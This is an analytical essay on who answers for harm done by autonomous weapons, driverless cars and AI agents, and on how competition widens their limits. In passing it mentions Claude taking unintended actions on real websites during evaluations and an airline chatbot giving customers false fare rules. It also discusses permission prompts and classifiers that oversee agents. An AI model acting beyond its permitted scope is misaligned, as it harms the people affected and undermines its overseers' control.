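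Sparrow was writing about machines with much more independence than a munition that searches a small area for radar signals. A commander who uses such a munition can be responsible for taking a known risk, even without choosing the exact target. Sparrow considered this reply to his argument and thought that holding the commander responsible became less fair as machines gained independence, because the commander would be blamed for choices that were less and less their own. His argument therefore applies more strongly to an AI agent that plans its own steps than to the munition. But it can be fair to make a firm pay for an agent's mistakes even if none of its employees deserves punishment.

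In a reply to the law scholar Kevin Jon Heller, Marta Bo disputes the idea that mistakes in war, whether or not AI causes them, will always leave gaps in accountability. Peter Königs asks in *Artificial Intelligence and Responsibility Gaps* (2022) why such gaps, if they exist, should worry anyone. If a careful commander causes an accident, it may be right to blame no one.

This argument is persuasive about a single accident, but less so if armed forces adopt weapons that cause many more accidents, because the people who chose the weapons could foresee the total. The decision that most deserves scrutiny may then be a ministry's purchase of the weapons or a general's policy on how wide the limits may be, rather than a commander's choice in a single operation.

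Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven (2018) proposed a "tracing" condition for checking whether someone is responsible for an outcome. At least one person who designed or used the system must have understood both what it could do and that others could fairly hold them responsible for its effects, so a signature on a form isn't enough by itself.

Tracing can fail even when investigators can identify people at each stage, as they could after a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado in 2003. Testers, route planners and operators each knew only part of what could go wrong, and probably nobody understood the whole danger. Better records would have made these people easier to identify, but not much more blameworthy. To meet the tracing condition, the army would have needed to give one person the test results, the flight routes and the authority to change the limits.

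The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish warns of the opposite problem, in which an operator who had little control gets the blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she compares such operators to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash, except that the operator protects the technology and its makers rather than the passengers. After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, prosecutors charged the safety driver but not Uber. The driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment. She had been looking at her phone, so she was at fault, but Uber had built a system that depended on one person staying alert for hours.

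Moving control from supervisors to the people who set the limits could just shift blame from one person with little control to another. A junior officer who must choose among three preset boxes, under orders to launch within five minutes, has little more control than the safety driver of a self-driving car. Before blaming the person who set the limits, an investigator should find out whether that person could have refused the task or narrowed the limits, and whether they knew how the system had failed before.

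### Who pays when a firm's agent does harm

In civil law, a victim can often get compensation without proving that any particular person had a guilty mind. *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a small Canadian case, is a simple example. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's website chatbot about reduced fares for people travelling after a death in the family. The chatbot told him he could apply within 90 days of buying his ticket. But Air Canada didn't accept applications after travel, and the chatbot's answer linked to a page with the correct rule.

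In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the airline argued that it wasn't liable for information its chatbot gave. Rivers (2024) said this in effect treated the chatbot as "a separate legal entity", and rejected the argument. He found that Air Canada hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and ordered it to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees. He didn't need to find out who had configured the chatbot or what they knew.

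The decision comes from a small-claims tribunal, and the law scholar Hedley (2024) called its analysis rather superficial. Higher courts may treat an agent that takes actions differently from a chatbot that gives wrong information. Even so, it would be strange if a firm had to compensate a customer for what its chatbot said but not for money its agent took.

Since 1 January 2026, a California law known as AB 316 has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in court that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The California Senate Judiciary Committee knew of no defendant who had used this defence successfully when it analysed an earlier version of the bill in *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025).

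Firms can still avoid liability for some accidents under the law. Business groups worried that the earlier version would stop defendants from presenting relevant evidence about an AI system. The final text, Section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code, expressly lets them present evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's share of the fault. If the shop's agent sends a woman's address to her stalker while following rules the shop wrote, the shop can't blame the agent, but it can still argue that it couldn't have foreseen the danger. A record of the limits the shop set might then hurt its case if it showed that staff had discussed hiding addresses and decided not to.

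Under the EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024), a manufacturer is liable if a defect in its product causes harm, and victims don't have to prove negligence. The directive counts software as a product and covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. When a case is too complex for the victim to prove a defect fully, a court may presume one if it seems likely.

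This may help victims whose harm nobody foresaw, but the directive compensates people only for death, injury, damage to property and the loss of personal data files. It doesn't cover a purely financial loss, such as a refund sent to the wrong account, and a business can't use it to claim for its own deleted database. In most cases a manufacturer can also escape liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time.

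In 2026, courts began to rule on AI agents directly. Amazon had sued the AI company Perplexity under anti-hacking laws over a shopping assistant that used Amazon's website on behalf of customers. On 4 August a federal appeals court ruled that Amazon was unlikely to win this claim and vacated an order that had blocked the assistant (Smith, 2026, *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI*). According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), the judges held that the user, not Perplexity, "accessed" Amazon's computers.

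If other courts applied that reasoning more widely, users might have to answer for what their agents do on other people's systems. But the ruling came at an early stage of the case and concerned only access under two hacking laws. It didn't decide who would pay if the assistant bought the wrong goods or damaged a website. Mealey's, a legal news service, reports that the judges noted the limits of their holding.

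A German court held Google liable for errors in its AI-generated search summaries. Commenting on the ruling in *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?*, Schneier and Sanders (2026) argue that the law should treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them, because firms could otherwise avoid liability by replacing people with AI. This is a sensible starting point for compensation. It is less helpful when a user, a firm and a software maker have each deployed part of the system, because a court would still have to decide how much each one owes.

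### A chief executive's signature

Financial regulators establish which executive is responsible before an accident happens. Under Rule 15c3-5, a broker's chief executive must certify every year that the firm's controls on market access comply with the rule and that the firm has carried out its annual review. This gives the executive a reason to ask hard questions before signing.

The signature covers the design of the controls, not each order, so it doesn't make the chief executive guilty of every mistake that gets through. Its value also depends on the quality of the review, and Knight Capital's review had missed the weaknesses that led to its 2012 losses. The SEC brought its case against the firm, not the chief executive, and the firm paid a $12 million penalty.

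A similar duty would suit firms that run AI agents, but a yearly signature could soon go out of date. An agent's model or tools may change several times in a year, and Waymo's school-bus recall showed that a software change can invalidate what people knew about a system. A firm could require a new signature whenever it changed the model or widened the agent's permissions, but this would work only if such changes were rare enough for the executive to study each one.

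### Recording who gave an agent its powers

If an agent books a flight or signs a contract, the other party needs to know whether anyone authorised it. Perplexity made this difficult for Amazon. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder?* (2026) reports that the company declined to have its assistant identify itself in a way that would have let Amazon recognise and block it.

South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, propose that agents carry proof of their authority. Their design extends the login standards that many websites already use, and combines three digital documents:

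- an ID token that identifies the user
- an agent-ID token that describes the agent, including its known limitations
- a delegation token, signed by the user, that links the other two and states what the agent may do and until when

Suppose a manager gives an agent a signed token that lets it book train travel for up to $500 until Friday. The booking site checks the manager's signature and can confirm that the token belongs to this agent. If the agent asks for a $700 ticket, the site can refuse. If the agent books the wrong train for $400, the token shows who authorized the agent, and the site's log shows how the agent used that authority.

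Under the doctrine of apparent authority, a person can be responsible for something an agent did without their authorisation if a reasonable outsider would think they had authorised it. A signed delegation lets a shop check what the user authorised instead of relying on appearances. It also gives the user proof when an agent goes beyond what they allowed.

A token can't prove that the manager who signed it had the right to delegate that much authority. *Provable Authority* (2026) proposes checking an agent's powers against the same company records that govern human employees, including their per-transaction and total limits. If the manager may spend only $300 on travel but signed for $500, the system would reject the booking.

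South and colleagues also suggest that an AI model could turn a user's plain request into precise permissions, which the user would then review. They acknowledge that users may miss subtle errors. The signature would still identify the user and might make them liable to the booking site. But if the model had turned "travel to Leeds" into permission to book travel anywhere, it would be unfair to blame the user as though they had chosen that limit. The system also puts privacy at risk, because the company that runs the login service could track a person's agents across many websites.

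### Limits that nobody chose

Many firms won't write their agents' limits themselves. Suppose a software vendor sells a shop a refund agent with a preset cap of $100 per refund and no cap on the daily total. An employee at the shop clicks "accept", and over one weekend the agent pays out $80,000 in fraudulent claims. The vendor knew nothing about the shop and the employee never considered the cap, so it is unclear whether either of them set the limits in a way that makes them accountable.

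This objection does little to stop customers from getting compensation. If the agent overcharged them instead, they could claim against the shop because it deployed the agent, regardless of who wrote the settings. Astris Law's *AI Agent Liability* cites Moffatt, Quoine and an Australian case about the travel site Trivago's hotel rankings as examples of courts treating an automated system's conduct as the firm's own. It warns company directors that a vendor's terms won't protect them.

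The vendor may also be liable. According to PYMNTS, an American court let discrimination claims proceed against Workday, which sells software that screens job applicants, on the theory that its tool had acted as an agent of the employers who used it. The ruling did not decide whether Workday was liable. In the EU, unsafe default settings might also count as a defect if they caused an injury, but not if the shop only lost money.

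The objection is much stronger when applied to blaming a person. Given how Anthropic's testers treated permission prompts, clicking "accept" is poor evidence that somebody thought about a setting. The employee may also have had no authority to change it. It makes more sense to blame a manager who bought the agent without asking how much it could spend in a weekend, or a vendor that left out a daily cap despite knowing that fraud was common.

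Vendors could make the choice more deliberate by leaving the most important limits blank. Before the agent could start, the shop would have to enter a daily cap beside a figure showing the most the shop could lose over a weekend. Some managers would still type in a large number to get past the screen, but the record would show that a named person had chosen the cap after seeing the possible loss.

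## Whether limits widen under competition

An army that has a person watch each munition may stop doing so if its enemy leaves munitions unwatched. A software firm whose agent keeps asking for permission may lose customers to a firm whose agent doesn't. Competition can loosen limits that were right when they were set, even if the system is no safer than it was then.

### A game between two armies

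Suppose two hostile armies must each decide whether to keep or widen the tight limits on their autonomous weapons. This table shows invented scores for how well each army does, with army A's score first. Higher is better.

| | B keeps its limits | B widens its limits |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps its limits | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A widens its limits | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If army B keeps its limits, army A gets 4 by widening its own limits and 3 by keeping them. If B widens, A gets 2 by widening and 1 by keeping. Widening is better for A whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both armies widen and get 2 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had kept their limits. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

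The result changes if widening also brings a loss greater than 1, for instance because the weapons hit friendly troops or allies withdraw their support. It can also change if the armies face the same choice every year. Suppose each army keeps its limits until it discovers that the other has widened, and then widens for good. An army that cheats gets 4 a year for the k years before its rival finds out, and 2 a year after that. An army that never cheats gets 3 a year. If each army values every year at a fraction δ of the year before, cheating doesn't pay as long as:

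δᵏ ≥ 1/2

With a discount factor of δ = 0.9, the limits hold if cheating is discovered within six years, but not if it takes seven. Limits that outsiders can check are therefore much easier to keep than limits written in software.

### Success and software updates

Limits can also widen without a rival. After 50 operations with no wrongful strike, officers may decide that their limits are needlessly tight. But a weapon with a 1% chance of a wrongful strike in each operation has a 61% chance of completing 50 operations without one. Those 50 operations also took place inside the old limits, so they are weak evidence of how the weapon would perform over a larger area or near a town.

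A software update can turn a supervised weapon into an unsupervised one. The ICRC wrote in 2021 that many remote-controlled weapons could already identify, track or select targets by themselves, so an army would need only a small investment to let them fire without a human too. It added that a malfunction or a hacker could have the same effect. The update leaves the camera, motor and warhead unchanged, so an inspector who examined only the hardware would not detect it.

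### Drones in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine is a good test because both sides jam radio links, which makes live supervision harder. In 2021 the ICRC knew of no autonomous weapons in use against people, apart from mines. It said armed forces used loitering munitions with autonomous modes against radars "and possibly vehicles". In October 2025 it still said autonomous weapons generally attacked only military objects, but it listed swarms and "offensive" loitering munitions among trends that could erode existing limits.

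The best-documented change is terminal guidance, in which software steers a drone through the last part of its attack. According to Velhan's *AI gives Ukrainian FPV drones battlefield boost*, which cites *Le Monde*, the Ukrainian TFL-1 module does this for the final 400 to 500 metres if the operator loses the link. The newsletter Trench Art dates large-scale use of AI targeting to 2025 for short-range drones and 2026 for longer-range fixed-wing drones.

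Terminal guidance doesn't make a drone an autonomous weapon if the operator has already picked the target. The ICRC doesn't count a weapon as autonomous if it only "locks on" to a target someone has already defined. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* found that Ukraine's AI systems typically don't find, select and attack targets entirely by themselves.

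Longer-range drones are harder to classify. Ukraine's defence ministry told Euromaidan Press (2026) that an operator flies such a drone to a predetermined square on the map, where its onboard computer takes over navigation and targeting. The drone is an autonomous weapon if the computer searches that square for any suitable vehicle, rather than for a particular fuel depot the operator has chosen.

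A defence source confirmed to Janes (2026) that Ukrainian forces had launched more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions at targets inside Russia in about three months. The Hornet has a range of over 200 kilometres, and most of the strikes used AI guidance and targeting. Janes describes its optical system as able to detect, track and attack targets autonomously, but we can't tell from this capability how often a person had already chosen the target.

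Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) describes a claim, published in June 2026, that Ukrainian forces tested a "Terminator mode" near Chasiv Yar around mid-2024, and that drones in this mode killed Russian soldiers without human oversight. Nobody had confirmed it by August. If it is true, at least one army had gone beyond the practice the ICRC described well before the ICRC published its 2025 paper.

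| Kind of limit | Practice the ICRC described in 2021 | Evidence up to late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Type of target | Military objects, not people | One unconfirmed report of attacks on soldiers |
| Duration and area | Autonomous mode for short periods; many weapons fixed in place | Munitions with a range of over 200 km, but no figures on how long they search by themselves |
| Scale | No figure given | Over 10,000 Hornets in three months, according to one source; no evidence that they coordinate as a swarm |
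| Supervision | Almost always in real time | Widespread guidance without a radio link, often after a person has chosen the target |

The weapons that companies offer are weaker evidence than any of the above. The ICRC noted in 2021 that companies were offering sentry guns that could fire by themselves, but it knew of no army that used them that way.

Armies have also found ways to resist jamming without giving up supervision. Russian forces leave drones on the ground beside Ukrainian supply routes and activate them when a target approaches, according to the Institute for the Study of War. Optical fibre connects these drones to their operators, and radio jamming doesn't affect it. Competition in Ukraine has clearly made drones less dependent on a radio link, but there is much less evidence that it has led armies to let drones choose their own targets.

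### Five states leave the mine ban

Treaty withdrawals are easier to count than changes in drone software. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania filed on 27 June 2025 to leave the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines, followed by Finland on 10 July and Poland on 20 August (Human Rights Watch, 2025). Withdrawal takes effect six months after filing, and Poland's, the last of the five, took effect on 20 February 2026 (Global Rift, *The Ottawa Treaty at 29*, 2026).

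*Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026) reports that no humanitarian disarmament treaty had lost so many members before. The five departing states gave Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine as their reason, and Finland, Lithuania and Poland plan to start producing mines. Russia never joined the treaty, and Landmine Monitor's *Major Findings* (2025) lists it among the states that have used anti-personnel mines extensively. The five were therefore in the position of the army in the game above that keeps its limits while its rival doesn't, and so gets only 1.

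But most members stayed. The treaty had 166 before the withdrawals, including the Marshall Islands and Tonga, which joined in 2025. Many of them have no hostile neighbour that lays mines, so they give up little by staying. Norway also borders Russia, but it didn't leave with the other five.

The treaty doesn't let a state leave while it is fighting a war. Ukraine instead declared in July 2025 that it was suspending the treaty's operation. The other members rejected this in December because the treaty has no provision for suspension, but they could not make Ukraine comply.

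Mines and explosive remnants of war killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the most since 2020, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026). The treaty bound all five states until the last days of that year, so their withdrawals can't explain the number.

### American mine policy

The United States never joined the treaty, so each president can change US rules on anti-personnel mines. In 2020 the White House cancelled a ban on using them outside the Korean Peninsula, arguing that the restrictions could put American forces at a "severe disadvantage" against their adversaries. President Biden introduced a stricter policy in 2022, which President Trump has since rescinded.

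On 2 December 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed the US Department of War's *Review of the Department of War's Policy on Landmines* (2025). (The Department of War is the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense.) An interim policy attached to this memorandum immediately removed the department's geographic limits on mines. It also lets the military's regional commanders authorise mines in major contingencies or "other exceptional circumstances" and inform the secretary afterwards.

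But the interim policy kept the time limit. Every mine must be designed to destroy itself within 30 days and have a backup that deactivates it. This applies even to hand-laid mines, so the rule is stricter than the 1996 protocol. The Pentagon apparently found the area limit more of a hindrance than the time limit, perhaps because a mine that lasts 30 days is enough to slow an advancing army.

The memorandum gave officials 90 days, until early March 2026, to recommend a permanent policy. In its 3 April letter, *US use of air-dropped landmine systems in Iran* (2026), Human Rights Watch was still asking Hegseth what the current policy was. The letter cites images that appear to show American Gator anti-vehicle mines near Iranian villages in March. Iranian state television said the devices had killed several people, according to CBS News, which couldn't verify the images. Even if genuine, the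 images don't prove that the new policy made a difference, because the policy it replaced dealt with anti-personnel mines.

### Wider service areas for driverless cars

In California, driverless-car companies need a regulator's permission to widen their limits. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles issues separate permits for testing with a driver, testing without one and offering a public service. A permit covers specific roads and conditions, and a company must apply again to extend them. The Public Utilities Commission separately licenses paid rides.

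In August 2023 the commission let Cruise and Waymo charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour, although the city's fire chief had objected. In October the Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. In March 2024 Waymo won permission to carry paying passengers in Los Angeles, and in November 2025 it opened freeway rides to the public. A year later, the department barred Waymo from the state's freeways because its cars had entered closed lanes.

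The limits mostly widened, but regulators tightened them twice when something went wrong. Competition was probably not the main reason for the widening, since Waymo kept expanding after Cruise, its main rival in San Francisco, stopped operating there. Waymo's good safety record on city streets is a more likely explanation. But that record was weak evidence about safety on freeways, and widening a limit because of success inside it generally has this problem.

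### How much freedom users give AI agents

Users of AI agents can widen the limits themselves, without a permit. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) examined this in Claude Code. People who had used the program fewer than 50 times let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while those who had used it about 750 times did so in over 40%.

But experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. (A turn lasts from when Claude starts work until it stops.) Many experienced users seem to have switched from approving each action to supervising Claude as it works. Part of the difference may also arise because people who dislike giving an agent so much freedom may stop using the program before they reach 750 sessions.

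Anthropic also measured how long Claude worked before it stopped. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed. The longest turns, at the 99.9th percentile, grew from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026, then shortened somewhat. The growth was smooth across model releases, so Anthropic thinks users' growing trust and ambition were partly responsible. This fits the idea that people loosen limits after a run of successes.

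More demanding work also got less supervision. On Anthropic's programming interface, which customers use to build their own agents, people were involved in 87% of the simplest actions but 67% of the most complex ones. Most of the actions were low-risk, and only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. Claude made all these classifications, and Anthropic couldn't see every check its customers had in place.

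By the summer of 2026 users had loosened the limits further. Anthropic reported in August that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks switched off. In June almost half of users had written a rule to let some commands run without approval, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. These figures measure different things from the February study, so they can't be combined with it into a single trend.

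Anthropic then made its automated classifier the default in place of human approval, first for most Claude Code subscribers in August and then, from late October, in most of its Claude apps. This loosened the limits for users who had read every approval prompt carefully, but tightened them for users who had turned off all the checks, because the classifier examines commands that would otherwise have run freely. It also overrides users' own rules if they are broad enough to allow any Python program.

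Competition gives firms a reason to ask users for fewer approvals. According to Anthropic, business customers who use the classifier complete about 25% more code changes. OpenAI's rival program, Codex, offers a similar automatic review and a mode with full access. A firm that required users to approve each command would probably lose some of them to one of these products. It might not gain much safety either, because people in Anthropic's experiment rarely stopped a dangerous command.

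### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 Anthropic came under pressure to drop limits on how the US military could use Claude. The military had used the model under a policy that banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The policy was purely contractual, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic had no technical means to enforce it and couldn't directly see what the Pentagon did with the model.

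In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the bans on mass surveillance and autonomous warfare. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave, and that existing surveillance law didn't account for what AI could do. He accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions and offered to help it move to another supplier.

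The government argued that a supplier shouldn't be able to veto lawful military operations. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* quotes Todd Blanche of the Justice Department, who wrote that control over military operations belongs to the president and the Pentagon and "not a tech company". Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, adds that the military faces uncertainty if an essential supplier keeps control over lawful uses. This worry is reasonable for a commander who has to plan around the tool, but it is weaker here because Anthropic couldn't stop an operation by technical means.

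Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026 and gave him three days to agree. He said the Pentagon "had many other vendors to choose from" that had never raised such concerns. In January he had ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. Suppliers therefore faced something like the armies' game, because a company that kept its limits could lose the work to one that didn't.

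Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that the company was a supply-chain risk, a label that can exclude a company from defence contracts. Anthropic challenged the government in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two legal powers.

On 27 August the district court in San Francisco ruled mostly for Anthropic. It found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism, although the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority held that the Pentagon had enough grounds to treat the continued use of Claude in its systems as a national-security risk, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation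 of Anthropic* (2026). The ruling supports restrictions on the military's use of Claude and on contractors' use of it for Pentagon work. Anthropic disagreed and said it was considering further review.

Anthropic kept its two limits even though this risked a contract worth up to $200 million and much of its other government business. But the limits applied only to its own model. The Pentagon can buy models from companies that accept its terms, so Anthropic's refusal probably did little to restrict autonomous weapons in general. Restrictions on those weapons still depend on the Pentagon's directive.

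### What has kept limits in place

In October 2026 Anthropic voluntarily tightened a limit by suspending live internet access for all its internal evaluations, after Claude took unintended actions on real websites. The suspension may have made some tests less realistic, but it didn't make the company's products less useful to customers. Limits like this are easier to keep because rivals gain little when one company adopts them.

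The same reasoning helps explain why some treaties have lasted. States banned blinding laser weapons in 1995, and no army is known to have used one in war since. Armies have many other ways to disable an enemy soldier, so they gain little by breaking the ban. Autonomous drones that can still attack when their signals are jammed offer a much bigger advantage, so states would have more reason to break a ban on them.

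Treaties can also slow a race. Because the mine ban requires six months' notice, Finland's neighbours knew it was leaving before it could lawfully lay any mines. In the game, this removes the cheater's years of secret advantage. But a notice period helps only if states withdraw openly. A state could stay in a treaty on autonomous weapons while secretly changing its drones' software, and outsiders might not detect the change. To make such a treaty hold, states would probably have to let inspectors examine software and records of attacks, which armies would be reluctant to do. No such treaty exists yet, and the November talks in Geneva ended without a mandate to negotiate one.

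Insurance could make firms pay for wider limits if insurers charged more for a larger service area or an agent with more permissions. So far it has done little to set limits. California requires driverless-car companies to have $5 million in insurance or an equivalent guarantee, but the sum is the same whether a company serves a few streets or a whole city. Insurers also need records of past losses to set a fair price, and few exist for a new kind of agent. Insurance is unlikely to restrain weapons, because ordinary policies usually exclude war and governments mostly pay for their own armed forces' mistakes.

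Licences that require evidence before each widening of the limits have a better record, at least for cars. California's regulators made companies apply for each extension and withdrew permission when cars failed. This didn't prevent the failures on the freeways, but it did stop a company from keeping its cars there for fear of falling behind a competitor. The rule works because the regulators don't profit from the cars and apply the same conditions to every company in the state.

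The Pentagon has a partial equivalent in its rule that officials must review an approved weapon again when its targets or environment change. Such a review can catch a careless widening of limits. But the reviewers work for the same government that wants an advantage over its rivals, so they are unlikely to stop it from deliberately widening its limits because an enemy has done so.
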